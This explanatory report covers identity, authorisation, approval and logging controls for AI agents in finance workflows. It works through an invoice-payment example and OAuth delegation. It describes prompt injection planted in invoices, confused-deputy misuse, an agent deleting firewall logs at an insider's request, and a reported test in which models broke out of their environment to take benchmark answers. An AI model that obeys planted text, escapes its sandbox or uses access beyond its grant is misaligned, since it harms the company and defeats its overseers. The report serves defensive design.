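# Controls for AI agents in business workflows: identity, authorisation, approval, logging and fallback

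## How an agent acts in a business process, and where control can be applied

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses steps towards a goal and carries them out through tools. In a company, the tools are mostly programs that staff already use, such as the mailbox, the purchasing system and the payment system. The agent acts in one of these programs by sending it a tool call, which is a structured request such as "pay this invoice". Companies now run agents that resolve IT requests, fill in compliance questionnaires, draft reports and process payroll.

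An agent that can change records or move money can make mistakes before anyone can intervene. Most of the controls against this are based on ones that accounts departments have long used, such as named users, spending limits, second signatures, ledgers and procedures for undoing mistakes. The five equivalent controls for agents are identity (who is acting), authorisation (what the agent may do), approval (when a person must agree), logging (what the system records) and fallback (what happens when something fails). These need some adapting because a language model chooses its own steps and may mistake text it reads for an instruction.

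### Agents, chatbots and fixed workflows

A chatbot answers in text, and a person decides what to do with the answer. Fixed workflow automation acts, but it follows steps a programmer set in advance. For example, it schedules a payment if the invoice matches the order and the amount is under the limit, and otherwise puts the invoice in a queue. An agent also acts, but it chooses the steps itself.

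Two terms from the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), published by Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), help distinguish agents from other software. Action-space is the range of actions an agent can take, which depends on its tools and its permissions to use them. Autonomy is how far it can decide for itself how to pursue a goal, which depends on its instructions and on how closely people are involved. A plain chatbot has almost no action-space, while a payment workflow may have a large action-space but no autonomy. Designers give an agent some of both and choose how much.

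An agent confined to a sandbox, a sealed-off environment, cannot affect any other system. One with access to internal databases can, and one with access to outside services can also affect other organisations. At each level of access, permission to read allows much less than permission to write. Computer-use agents have the broadest access, since they operate a screen, mouse and keyboard and can do whatever a person could do with them. They are awkward to control because their actions are not limited to a short list of defined requests that can be checked.

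IMDA distinguishes four levels of autonomy by how much a person is involved. The person may review every action, work alongside the agent and approve significant steps, approve only critical steps and failures, or only observe, perhaps with an audit afterwards. Restricting either the agent's tools or its autonomy makes it safer. Removing a tool makes the agent less capable, while adding a person takes up that person's time and attention for as long as the agent runs.

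Some processes don't need an agent. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (Song, 2026), which describes a method for specifying and testing company agents, recommends using one only where evaluation shows benefits that justify the added cost, delay and complexity. If every supplier sends invoices in the same electronic format, a fixed workflow will pay them and be more predictable than an agent. An agent becomes useful when invoices arrive as scans and free-form emails, with part deliveries and queries mixed in. Even then, most company systems are hybrids that combine fixed rules with a model that has limited discretion.

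### One invoice, from email to payment

Take an invented case. Maria is a clerk in accounts payable, the department that pays suppliers' bills, and she may approve payments up to $10,000. An agent works for her. It reads incoming invoices, matches them with purchase orders and pays them under these rules:

| Proposed payment | What happens | Human involvement |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $2,000, bank details unchanged | The agent pays | Maria can observe and audit |
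| Above $2,000 and up to $10,000 | The payment waits | Maria approves or rejects |
| Up to $10,000, bank details changed | The payment waits | Maria approves or rejects |
| Above $10,000 | The system refuses | None: the action lies outside the agent's action-space |

An invoice for $7,400 arrives by email. It matches its purchase order but names a new bank account. A check could be applied at each step that follows.

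1. The email lands in the accounts-payable mailbox. A filter can examine the sender and the attachment, and the system can label the whole message as untrusted, since anyone who knows the address can write to it.
2. The model reads the invoice and extracts the supplier, the amount, the order number and the bank account. Code can insist on a strict format: the amount must be a number, and the supplier must exist in the company's records.
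3. The agent looks up the purchase order and the supplier's record through read-only tool calls. The purchasing system can check which agent sent the request and which records it may see. The order matches, but an order covers goods and prices and is no evidence of who owns the new account. A failed lookup needs care here. Song separates a search that found nothing from a search that did not complete: if the supplier database times out, the agent must not carry on as though the bank details were unchanged.
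4. The agent proposes a payment of $7,400 to the new account, against this order. This is the most valuable place for a check, because the action now has exact terms and no money has left the company. Code compares the amount with the limits and the account with the one on file. Either comparison alone would send this payment to review.
5. The payment waits at an approval gate, a point where an action stops until an authorised person accepts or rejects it. Maria sees the amount, the old account and the new one, and phones the supplier on the number already on file. Her approval should cover this payment to this account and nothing else.
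6. The payment system sends the money, using a credential (a key, certificate or token that proves authority) that the agent never holds. It can check that the payment still matches what Maria approved, and that nobody has already paid the same invoice.
7. The system records the outcome, and someone later reconciles the bank statement with the company's books. A check this late cannot prevent a loss, though it can shorten the time before somebody notices and tries to recall the money.

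The model's part ends once it has proposed the payment. Whether the money moves then depends on ordinary software and on Maria.

### Why the limit belongs outside the model

The company could have skipped most of this and written rules such as "never pay more than $2,000 without asking Maria" into the agent's prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every task. That would work most of the time, but a prompt only influences what the model does and does not guarantee it. Models sometimes misread instructions, call the wrong tool, or call the right tool with the wrong amount.

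An attacker can also cause the problem deliberately through prompt injection, which is text in material the agent reads that the model treats as an instruction. It works because the company's rules and the supplier's email both reach the model as text, and the model can't reliably tell which of them carries authority. An invoice could include a sentence telling the software that someone has already approved the new account. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, written by the Australian Signals Directorate and cyber security agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, lists phishing emails and web search as routes for such text. This agent has to read strangers' emails to do its job, so the company can't remove the exposure by keeping outside text away from it.

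Prompts can also be inconsistent and hard to maintain. Different users write them differently, as IMDA points out, whereas a rule in the system applies to everyone in the same way. Song adds that every sentence in a long prompt can affect every other, so an edit that fixes one case often breaks another. Song also notes that a new version of the model can change the agent's behaviour even when nobody has changed the code.

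The other controls therefore rest on the principle that the model proposes an action and a separate system decides whether to allow it and, if so, carries it out. In Song's design, that system marks each proposal as authorised, needing approval or denied, and records both the proposal and the decision. The agent may not get round a denial by trying another tool or another agent. The checks must hold even if the model obeys an instruction planted in a document. In Maria's case, even a fully deceived model must be unable to pay $7,400 to a new account without her approval. Song's paper offers worked examples but no controlled experiment, so the principle rests on the strong argument that a rule the model cannot alter does not depend on the model's judgement.

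The principle has limits. Some risks can't be reduced to fixed rules. Harmful content, for example, takes too many forms to list, and IMDA accepts that a model may detect it better. Rules also miss whatever they don't check, so code that looks only at amounts and accounts will let through an $1,800 invoice for goods that never arrived if the supplier's details are unchanged. The data behind the rule also needs protection, because an agent that can edit the supplier's record can make a new account look like the old one.

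The outside system is also software, and a capable model may find flaws in it. In July 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) described a test in which OpenAI set several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, to solve a cyber security benchmark. The models got out of their test environment, partly by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in third-party software, and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to obtain the solutions. OpenAI had deliberately left off the safeguards that normally restrict such activity, so the test was far from an ordinary office deployment, but it is still a good reason to put more than one barrier between an agent and the bank.

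### What each control needs from the others

Companies often buy or build the five controls separately. They don't work separately.

A system can enforce an agent's permissions only if it can identify the agent. If the agent logs in with Maria's password, the payment system applies Maria's $10,000 approval limit instead of the agent's $2,000 limit.

An approval request needs to specify the action. If Maria clicks "yes" to "process today's invoices", she doesn't know what she is approving, and the new bank account goes through under her name. She needs to see the amount, payee and account to judge a payment, so the system has to hold the tool call in its final form before it asks her.

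Logs need to identify who acted and define what they did. An entry reading "Maria, payment, $7,400" can't establish responsibility if the agent shares her login, or if nobody can tell what she saw when she approved. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a similar case. A company gives a procurement agent broad access to finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses and gains the agent's privileges, making the agent what security engineers call a confused deputy. The attacker then alters contracts and approves payments, and the logs look legitimate because every action is recorded under the name of a trusted agent.

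Fallback depends on identity, authorisation, approval and logging. To stop a misbehaving agent, someone must know which credential to revoke. To repair the damage, they must know which payments went out, which are still waiting and who approved them. IMDA recommends denying an action by default when the approval system fails or the human supervisor is unreachable, which engineers call failing closed. This requires a check that can block the action, and an agent whose limits exist only in its prompt has no such check.

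The order in which a company builds these controls therefore matters. If it starts with an approval screen because that is the most visible control, and leaves identity for later, it will collect approvals that it cannot link to a specific agent.

### How things stand

Some companies already run agents around the clock. IMDA describes one, Stability Solutions, whose 26 agents work across almost all of its functions, from software engineering to marketing. This is the company's account of its own system, and it does not show how well an agent pays invoices. IMDA warns that people struggle to detect and stop an unauthorised action before it does harm because agents decide so quickly. An agent that runs overnight may make many tool calls before anyone looks, and only a check on each call will cover them all.

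The largest recent incident involving a company's own AI tool is the theft of about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance on 29 October 2026. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) describes the attack, drawing on Binance's incident report. In June an engineer downloaded a tampered developer tool. Binance caught the infection and replaced his computer, but the attackers had already learned who his colleagues were. In September they lured a second engineer into a fake job interview with a coding test that contained malware. On 20 October they used his computer and an internal AI tool to take control of two wallet developers' systems. Nine days later they used stolen credentials to run a malicious script against the service that signs withdrawals, and emptied five wallets of one currency within four minutes.

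People disagree about how much AI mattered in the Binance theft. Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, said afterwards that "AI is just making hacking so much easier now", as quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Binance's $6.3 Billion Hack* (2026). Ori Segal, who runs a security company, disagreed in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*. Segal said the only new element was that the victim's own AI tool helped the attackers. The rest was a poisoned software package, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and an over-broad deployment permission, and "none of it required a model". That may be a slight overstatement, because the attackers won the engineer's trust with personal photos and videos, and it is unclear whether AI fabricated them (Landymore, 2026, *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding*).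 Landymore's headline overstates AI's role by more, since it attributes the theft to an infection that Binance had found and cleaned up in June.

Segal's account of this incident is more convincing. Zhao may well be right about hacking in general, but the reported steps are nearly all conventional. That is more worrying for a company deploying agents, because the weak points were Binance's own permissions and credentials. EconoTimes' *Binance Tightens Employee Access After This Year’s AI Push* reports that the exchange's co-chief executive said it had loosened some staff permissions during the year's AI push and was now tightening them. Binance's first statement, *Security Incident Update*, reported no evidence that anyone had stolen the wallets' private keys. The attackers had reached a system from which they could submit withdrawals. A service that pays anyone with a valid credential checks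 identity without judging whether the payment should be made.

Governments differ on how much agents should be allowed to do. In May 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate and partner agencies from the Five Eyes intelligence alliance advised organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. They argue that agents inherit the weaknesses of language models, that every added tool or data source gives attackers another way in, and that one component's error can spread to the others. Methods for testing and securing agents are also immature, and models may behave differently when they are being evaluated. Until those methods improve, the agencies want organisations to expect unexpected behaviour from agents and to prioritise reversibility and containment over efficiency.

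Singapore's IMDA instead sorts uses by risk, based on likelihood and impact. Both vary enormously between an agent that summarises meetings and one that executes financial transactions. IMDA also argues that people cannot continuously oversee every agent at scale, and that those who try grow tired and start to trust the machine too much. Human attention should therefore go to high-stakes and irreversible actions. One of its case studies is a payroll agent, whose task is hard to call low-risk or non-sensitive. The agent pays salaries under a ceiling set in advance, and hardware blocks anything outside its authority.

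The agencies and IMDA disagree less than they appear to. The Five Eyes document recommends human approval of high-impact actions, which would have little purpose if agents were never involved in them. The Australian Signals Directorate's July notice recommended starting with lower-risk uses and expanding autonomy and privileges as assurance matures. IMDA warns against using OpenClaw, an open-source agent with weak default security, for financial transactions in its current form. The agencies rely largely on hypothetical scenarios and IMDA on companies' accounts of their own systems, so their remaining disagreement is a matter of judgement about how much unmeasured risk to accept.

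Under a literal reading of the May advice, Maria's agent would prepare payments and she would send every one. Singapore's approach permits the unreviewed $2,000 band from the start, if the company has assessed the risk and can tolerate what remains of it. The July notice suggests a sequence that satisfies both. The agent only prepares payments at first, and the company lets it send those in the $2,000 band without review once its record on small invoices justifies that.

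## Giving each agent its own identity and a responsible owner

Maria's agent has to log in to the mailbox, the purchasing system and the payment service. The quickest way to arrange this is to reuse an existing account, such as Maria's own or a service account (a login for software rather than for a person). Either works well enough in a trial, so companies often keep it when the agent goes into daily use.

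### What a borrowed login hides

Suppose the company has a service account called finance-automation, and three programs use it: the invoice agent, a nightly reporting script and a second agent that updates supplier records. One morning, staff find that a supplier's bank details have changed, and nobody remembers changing them. The log shows only that finance-automation made the change at 2:14 a.m. Any of the three programs could have done it, and so could anyone who had copied the password. The company can prevent further changes only by disabling the account, which stops all three programs.

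The shared account also needs every permission that any of the three programs needs. The invoice agent can therefore edit supplier records, although it only needs to read them. If it changed the bank account on file to match the one on the $7,400 invoice, the comparison between the two would show no mismatch.

Giving an agent an employee's login causes a different problem. Because the log records the agent's payments under Maria's name, she can't show that she didn't make a bad payment, and if she did make it, she can plausibly blame the agent. Security engineers call the missing property non-repudiation, meaning that the person who took an action cannot later credibly deny it. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 blog post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), names financial transactions as an area that depends on non-repudiation and reports that people commonly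 give agents their personal and company credentials.

The same thing happens less visibly when an employee runs an agent on a laptop under their own user account. Each command carries the employee's name and permissions, and the company may have no central record that the agent exists.

### How many organisations can tell agents from people

The Cloud Security Alliance, a not-for-profit industry body, surveyed 228 IT and security professionals online in January 2026. *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026) reports that 52% of respondents said their agents used an identity belonging to an application or workload, 43% said agents used shared or generic service accounts, and 31% said agents operated under a human user's identity. Only 36% said their agents had dedicated identities. The answers overlap because many organisations use several methods.

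In the survey, 32% of organisations could distinguish between human and AI agent activity "very clearly". The headline figure overstates this result by saying that the other 68% "cannot clearly distinguish between human and AI agent activity", when some of them may be able to do so fairly well. The survey also found that 69% agreed they could trace an agent's actions back to their context or initiator, though only 25% agreed strongly. These results are compatible because an investigator may be able to reconstruct who did what from several logs without being able to see it at a glance.

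Aembit, which sells identity and access software for agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions. The answers about practice are more trustworthy than those about worries, because respondents who report that agents share accounts are describing an existing arrangement. But the sample of 228 responses is too small to give a precise rate for companies in general.

The survey also suggests that people take shortcuts because using an existing account saves most of the work of setting up and maintaining authentication. Asked how long that work takes for a typical agent, 17% of respondents said less than a day, 23% one to three days, 20% four to ten days and 7% longer. The other third didn't know.

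### The life of an agent identity

IMDA sets out four requirements for an agent's identity:

- It is unique, and the agent can prove it cryptographically.
- A human user, a department or a supervising agent is accountable for it.
- Records show the capacity in which the agent acted, such as independently or on behalf of a particular person.
- A central system issues and tracks all agent identities and their permissions.

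A company has to keep meeting these requirements for as long as the agent exists, starting with registration. The registry is a list of every agent the company permits, and the entry for Maria's agent might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Name | invoice-agent, which the company will never reuse |
| Purpose | Match supplier invoices with purchase orders and pay them within set limits |
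| Owner | The head of accounts payable, with a named deputy |
| Technical contact | The engineer who maintains the agent |
| User | Maria |
| Approved version | The model, prompt and list of tools that passed testing |
| Next review | In six months |

The owner answers for the agent's purpose and can have the agent changed or withdrawn. Maria uses the agent and approves its larger payments, but she is the wrong owner because she can't answer for its purpose or have it changed or withdrawn. In one of IMDA's case studies, PwC Singapore divides responsibility for a report-drafting system similarly. A use case owner is accountable for responsible use, a central AI team builds and maintains the system, and the staff who use it check what it produces.

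Many organisations haven't settled who is responsible for their agents. In Baron's survey, 28% said the security team decided how agents authenticate and gain access, 21% said developers and 19% said IT, while 9% had no clear owner. Fifteen percent were unsure who was responsible when an agent did something unintended. IMDA allows a department to be accountable, but a named person is better, because someone has to respond when the agent goes wrong. The registry should be connected to staff records so that ownership passes to someone else when the owner leaves.

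The company then issues the agent a credential. Many early deployments use an API key, a string of characters that a program sends with each request, like a password. NIST points out that an API key doesn't prove identity, since anyone who obtains it can use it, and that people often leave keys unprotected in configuration files and logs. A cryptographic credential instead uses a pair of keys. The private key stays with the agent's software, and a trusted authority signs a certificate linking the public key to the agent's name.

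The agent then proves its identity each time it connects to another system. In mutual TLS, a two-way version of the protocol behind secure websites, each side presents its certificate and uses its private key to sign data specific to that connection. A thief who copies only the certificate can't produce the signature. In Maria's case, this proof lets the agent submit its proposal for the payment checks, but the separate credential needed to move the money stays in the payment system.

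Credentials also need replacing, which engineers call rotation. A stolen credential works only until it expires or someone revokes it, and its lifetime also affects how quickly the company can stop an agent. In Baron's survey, 20% replaced agents' credentials continuously or at each use, 17% daily or weekly, 21% monthly or less often, and 9% rarely or never, while 33% didn't know. People forget to rotate keys by hand, so software should do it.

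A registry shows which agents the company has approved, but others may be running too. Cloud Security Alliance research found that 82% of enterprises have unknown AI agents in their environments. To find them, the company should periodically compare the registry with evidence of what is running, such as login records, active credentials, cloud workloads and bills for model use. The check should also cover agents built into purchased software. IMDA suggests asking the suppliers of these agents for per-agent identity tokens and logs of tool calls. An unregistered agent needs an owner or must be shut down, and a registered agent that nobody has used for months should probably be removed.

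To remove an agent, the company revokes its certificate, closes its accounts in every connected system and deletes any API keys it used. The company keeps the agent's registry entry, marked as retired, so that staff can still trace past log entries to an owner. SCIM, a standard for creating, updating and removing accounts across systems, can automate part of this.

Few companies seem to have formal policies for creating AI identities. In a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and the security company Oasis Security, 78% of organisations had none (*79% of IT Pros Feel Ill-Equipped to Prevent Attacks Via Non-Human Identities*, 2026). Leftover credentials are a particular danger with agents. NIST warns that an agent pursuing a goal may find and use them to gain more access than it should have.

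### How software proves what it is

If an agent needs a password to obtain its first certificate, someone must still store and protect that password. Workload identity avoids this by identifying running software from where and how it runs. SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) is a widely used open standard for workload identity, and SPIRE is a program that implements it. The NIST concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) includes both among the standards that NIST may use in a demonstration project on agents.

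An administrator first writes a rule that matches a description of some software with a name. The name combines the company's trust domain, meaning the systems for which one authority vouches, with a path such as finance/invoice-agent. SPIRE then makes two checks, which engineers call attestation:

1. It checks the machine. A SPIRE helper program on each machine proves to a central server where it is running, for example with a signed document from the cloud provider or a key held in a security chip.
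2. It checks the software. When the invoice agent requests an identity, the helper finds out from the operating system which process is calling. It can look at the user account that runs the process, a fingerprint of the program file or the container image, which is the package containing the program and its supporting files.

If the results match the rule, the server signs a certificate containing the agent's SPIFFE name, a public key, and the certificate's start and expiry times. The private key never leaves the machine. By default, SPIRE's certificates last an hour, and the helper replaces them well before they expire, so nobody has to rotate them by hand.

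A directory should record the agent's owner, purpose and spending limit, which the certificate doesn't contain. IMDA gives Microsoft Entra Agent ID as an example of a company identity system extended to agents. Many companies already keep their staff accounts in the Entra directory. In the version Microsoft previewed in late 2025, administrators create each agent identity from a blueprint, a template for agents of one kind. Each identity has a sponsor, a person who is responsible for the agent's purpose and decides whether to keep the agent.

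In this design, the blueprint holds the credential and uses it to obtain access tokens for the agent identities under it, which have no passwords or keys of their own. A company with twenty similar invoice agents can therefore manage one credential instead of twenty, and can switch off the whole group at once. But someone who steals the blueprint's credential may be able to act as any of the twenty agents, so it needs the strongest protection. Workload identity is one way to avoid storing it as a password.

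### What the name should refer to

An agent is harder to name than an employee because the name could refer to the model, the configuration, a running instance or a role, and these change at different speeds.

The model is the worst thing to attach an identity to, because the invoice agent and a recruitment agent may both use the same model yet need entirely different permissions. Identifying the exact configuration (the model version, prompt and tools together) is precise, but then correcting a typing error in the prompt would create a new agent that needs its permissions granted again. Naming each instance, or running copy, helps an investigator find a particular run, but an instance may exist for only a few minutes, and nobody can sensibly set a spending limit for each one.

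A role such as "invoice agent for accounts payable" lasts longer and means something to the people who set its permissions, but it can hide changes. The agent that passed testing in March and the one running in June may have the same name but different models and prompts.

It is therefore best to attach the permanent name, owner and permissions to the role, and to record which configuration and instance took each action. SPIFFE fits this well because it lets several copies of one program share a name while each holds its own key. NIST says that short-lived agents should have equally short-lived credentials and permissions.

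An agent keeps the same name when its prompt or model version changes, but the new version shouldn't receive a credential until it has passed testing and the owner has approved it. Adding a tool also requires a review of the agent's permissions. If the agent gets a new purpose, such as negotiating prices with suppliers, it should get a new identity, because the old approval and track record were for a different job. At PwC Singapore, the central AI team monitors for model changes and puts updates through the company's standard change process, so the staff who use the system don't have to deal with them.

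Attestation can enforce part of this. If the prompt and settings are inside the container image, any edit changes the image's fingerprint, and SPIRE won't issue a certificate until an administrator updates the rule. Attestation won't detect a changed prompt if the agent downloads it from a database after starting, because the image stays the same. It also can't check a model that runs on the provider's computers. For such a model, the company should use a fixed version where the provider allows it, and repeat its tests regularly in case the behaviour changes anyway.

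### NIST's questions and its work since

Many of these choices have no agreed standard yet. Booth and colleagues mostly pose questions in their concept paper, which was open for comment from 5 February to 2 April 2026. They ask which metadata an agent's identity needs, whether that metadata should be fixed or change with the task, and whether the identity should be tied to particular hardware, software or organisational boundaries. They also ask what counts as strong proof of an agent's identity and how to issue, update and revoke its keys.

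Other questions concern controls that depend on identity, including how to give an agent least privilege (only the permissions its present task needs) when nobody can fully predict its actions, how to link an agent to the person who authorised it, how to make logs tamper-proof, and how to limit the damage from prompt injection. The project would initially cover only agents inside an organisation, because the organisation has more control over them, and would exclude external agents from untrusted sources. It therefore wouldn't help Maria's company identify an agent that sends an invoice from an unknown supplier.

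The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the description of a conference session on 10 November. NIST has since published a summary of the comments and now takes feedback continuously, according to *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a page from its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE). The page now uses "SI", for super intelligence, where the paper used "AI".

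In September NIST (2026) also finalised guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse. Its series of posts on agent identity began with *Back to the Future* and continued on 27 October with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). The demonstration project was still only planned in November, so companies don't yet have the tested example designs that NIST intends to produce.

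Unsettled questions about agent identity are a poor reason to delay giving each agent its own identity and owner. NIST argued in an August post that existing standards, including SPIFFE, provide short-lived and narrowly limited credentials. A registry with named owners needs no new technology. The unsettled questions matter more for agents that work across several organisations than for one that pays invoices inside a single company.

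### Why a valid identity is no guarantee of good behaviour

A certificate shows that a request came from software holding a particular private key. Attestation also shows that the software matched its registered description when it received the certificate. Neither shows whether the request is sensible or honest.

Suppose the $7,400 invoice contains a planted instruction, and the model follows it and proposes a payment to a criminal's account. The payment service checks the certificate and finds the right name, a valid signature and forty minutes left before expiry, because the request really does come from the company's own invoice agent. Attestation also passes, since the attacker changed only the text the model read, not the program or the machine. A mistake, such as misreading $740 as $7,400, would pass the same identity checks.

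The other checks still depend on identity, because the payment service must identify the agent before it can apply the agent's own limits. But if the agent works for both Maria and a colleague with a lower approval limit, its certificate alone doesn't show which person it is acting for.

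## Acting for a user or for another agent

Suppose Maria shares the agent with a colleague, Daniel, who may approve payments only up to $1,000. If the payment service checks only the agent's certificate, it will treat them alike, and Daniel can use the agent to make payments he couldn't make himself.

### The confused deputy

Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem, after Hardy's 1988 paper. *The Confused Deputy* tells a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates code, and name a file to receive its debugging output. Staff had given the compiler permission to write to any file in its own directory so that it could record statistics there. The directory also held the company's billing records. One customer, who had no permission to write to the billing file, named it as the place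 for the debugging output, and the compiler used its own permission to overwrite the records.

Hardy rejected the idea of making the compiler check file names because the directory held other sensitive files, staff would keep adding more, and some people had good reasons to write there. The underlying fault was that the compiler had authority from two sources, the customer who ran it and the company that installed it, but could not specify which it was using. Hardy's solution was the capability, a reference that identifies a file and permits its holder to use it. A customer would pass the compiler a capability for the output file, but could not pass one for the billing file without already holding that capability.

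The invoice agent is in a similar position. A supplier provides the account number, as the customer provided the file name, and the company provides the authority to pay. The agent is also easier to misuse than the compiler, because text in an invoice can change which task it carries out.

In the procurement scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, the agent could become a confused deputy because the company gave it broad access to avoid friction and reviewed its permissions only at deployment. Other agents had also come to rely on its output.

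In another hypothetical example from the agencies, an agent that installs software updates can write to files across the company's devices. An insider asks it to apply a security patch and also to clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs, although the insider isn't in the IT group that is allowed to do so. Narrower permissions would have helped in both cases, but an update agent may need wide access to do its job. The system therefore has to check the permissions of the person asking as well as those of the agent.

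### Impersonation and delegation

Companies commonly use OAuth for this. It is a family of standards that gives a program limited access to a service without the user's password. An authorisation server, usually part of the company's login system, issues an access token, which the program sends with each request.

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues) distinguishes between impersonation and delegation. With impersonation, an agent making payments for Maria uses a token that identifies only her, so the payment service can't distinguish the agent from her. The token can still limit the agent to certain actions or expire after a few minutes, which makes it safer than her password. With delegation, the token identifies both of them and shows that the agent is acting with some of Maria's authority. Delegation is better for payments because the service can apply the agent's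 $2,000 limit and record both names.

### How a token exchange works

Maria's agent gets a delegated token in four steps:

1. Maria signs in to the agent's web page. The authorisation server issues a token that identifies her. Its audience, meaning the program that should accept it, is invoice-agent.
2. The agent sends this token back to the authorisation server as the "subject token", along with an "actor token" that proves its own identity. It names the payment service as its target and requests a scope, which is a label for a type of action, such as "payments:propose".
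3. The server authenticates the agent and validates both tokens. For signed tokens like these, it should check the signature, issuer, expiry time and audience. It then decides whether this agent may act for Maria. Her token can include a "may_act" field naming the agent, or the server can consult the company's own list.
4. The server signs and returns a new token for the payment service.

The contents of the new token might look like this:

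```json
{
  "iss": "company-login",
  "aud": "payment-service",
  "sub": "maria",
  "act": { "sub": "invoice-agent" },
  "scope": "payments:propose",
  "exp": 1796634300
}
```

The top-level "sub", for subject, is Maria, and "act" identifies the agent as the actor. The "exp" field gives the expiry time in seconds since the start of 1970, here 9:05 a.m. UTC on 7 December 2026. If anyone edits the token, the signature no longer matches.

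Under the standard, the authorisation server decides whether the new token identifies both parties, so the payment service should reject an agent's token that has no "act" field. The standard also applies every requested permission at every requested service. If the agent requests one token to read and to pay at the purchasing system and the payment service, the token allows both actions at both. It is safer to request a separate token for each service.

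Another common mistake is to check the incoming user token for the wrong audience. *A Gateway Architecture for Enterprise MCP Authentication* (Kumar, Wang and Manoharan, 2026) describes one organisation's gateway, a shared enforcement point between agents and dozens of tool servers, where this was the most common misconfiguration. Maria's first token is meant for invoice-agent, and only the new one is meant for the payment service. If an administrator sets the authorisation server to expect "payment-service" on the incoming token, every genuine exchange fails.

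An administrator in a hurry might fix this by turning off the audience check. A token that Maria gave to an unrelated application could then be exchanged for one that works at the payment service. Kumar and colleagues don't report how often this mistake occurred, but the company can easily test for it by submitting a token meant for another application and confirming that the server refuses it.

### Working out what the agent may do

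The payment service now knows who is involved, but it still needs a rule for what they may do together. The safest rule is that an action must be within Maria's permissions, the agent's permissions and the task grant, which is the authority given for this particular job. In set notation:

effective authority = user's permissions ∩ agent's permissions ∩ task grant

Suppose the task is to process the invoices that arrived today:

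| Proposed action | Maria's permissions | Agent's permissions | Task grant | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay $1,800 to a known account for one of today's invoices | Yes | Yes | Yes | The agent pays |
| Pay $7,400 to the new account | May approve | May only propose | Yes | The payment waits for Maria |
| Pay $1,800 to a known account for last month's invoice | Yes | Yes | No | Refused |
| Open Maria's payslip | Yes | No | No | Refused |
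| Pay $12,000 | No | No | No | Refused |

Maria's approval of the $7,400 invoice lets the payment system send that one payment. It doesn't change the agent's authority or let the agent send anything itself.

Under the rule, the agent may pay a $1,500 invoice without review when it works for Maria, but not when it works for Daniel, because he may approve only up to $1,000. The rule would also have prevented the deletion of the firewall logs, since the insider had no right to delete them.

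Companies have to put this rule into their own policies. The gateway that Kumar and colleagues describe applies part of it by never letting an agent exceed its user's role. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes that services evaluate the subject and the actor as a pair, but leaves each company to decide which actors may act for whom. A scope such as "payments:propose" also can't express a $2,000 limit or a condition about bank details, so each payment needs a separate policy check.

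*AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes attaching such conditions to the token itself. In one example, an agent may add an item to a shopping cart only if the amount is $50 or less.

The task grant is the easiest of the three to get wrong. "Process today's invoices" covers any invoice a stranger emails today, while a grant that lists the open purchase orders is much narrower. The agent shouldn't write its own grant, because an instruction planted in an email could cause it to ask for a broader one.

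### Passing work to a second agent

Suppose the invoice agent asks another agent, supplier-check, to look up the history of the supplier's bank account. After a further exchange, the token for the purchasing system might contain:

```json
{
  "iss": "company-login",
  "aud": "purchasing-system",
  "sub": "maria",
  "act": {
    "sub": "supplier-check",
    "act": { "sub": "invoice-agent" }
  },
  "scope": "suppliers:read",
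  "exp": 1796634180
}
```

Maria is still the subject. The outer actor, supplier-check, is making the request, and the actor nested inside it is the agent that passed the work to it. A third agent would add another layer of nesting.

The nested names only record who acted earlier, and Jones and colleagues require the purchasing system to ignore those earlier actors when it decides whether to allow a request. The format does not stop supplier-check from receiving a broader scope than the invoice agent had. The authorisation server has to prevent that by giving each new token no more authority and no later expiry time than the last one, and by limiting how many times agents can pass work on.

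In this case, supplier-check's read access to supplier records lasts two minutes less than the invoice agent's permission to propose payments. Supplier-check may have permission to edit those records when it works for the purchasing department, but it can't use that permission here.

Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, also say that authority must shrink at each hop. They find that OAuth handles a single hop well but that companies have no deployed standard for verifying longer chains. An agent's answer can be wrong even when the chain is valid. If supplier-check reports that the new account is genuine, the invoice agent should pass this to Maria as information and not treat it as her approval.

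Revoking authority is harder than granting it, because a token exchange happens once and creates no lasting link between the old token and the new one. If the company revokes Maria's original token at 9:01, the invoice agent's token still works until 9:05 unless the company has built a way to pass the revocation on.

Short token lifetimes limit the damage, and one example from Jones and colleagues uses a token that lasts one minute. The payment service can also check with the authorisation server that a token is still valid before each payment, though this adds a delay and stops payments whenever that server is down. Services also shouldn't reuse old decisions. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a customer support agent that keeps relying on stored permissions after an attacker has compromised one of its components.

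### Tokens that an agent can narrow itself

With token exchange, the invoice agent must contact the authorisation server every time it passes on work. *AIP* (Prakash, 2026) proposes the Agent Identity Protocol, which lets the agent narrow a token without contacting a server.

The person or system that starts the work signs a first block that sets the permitted actions, a spending limit, the maximum number of hops and an expiry time. An agent that passes on the work adds a block signed with its own key. This block names the next agent, states the purpose and can only reduce what the earlier blocks allow. If an agent tries to add a permission, verification fails. The design resembles Hardy's capabilities, because the token carries the authority and each holder passes on only part of it.

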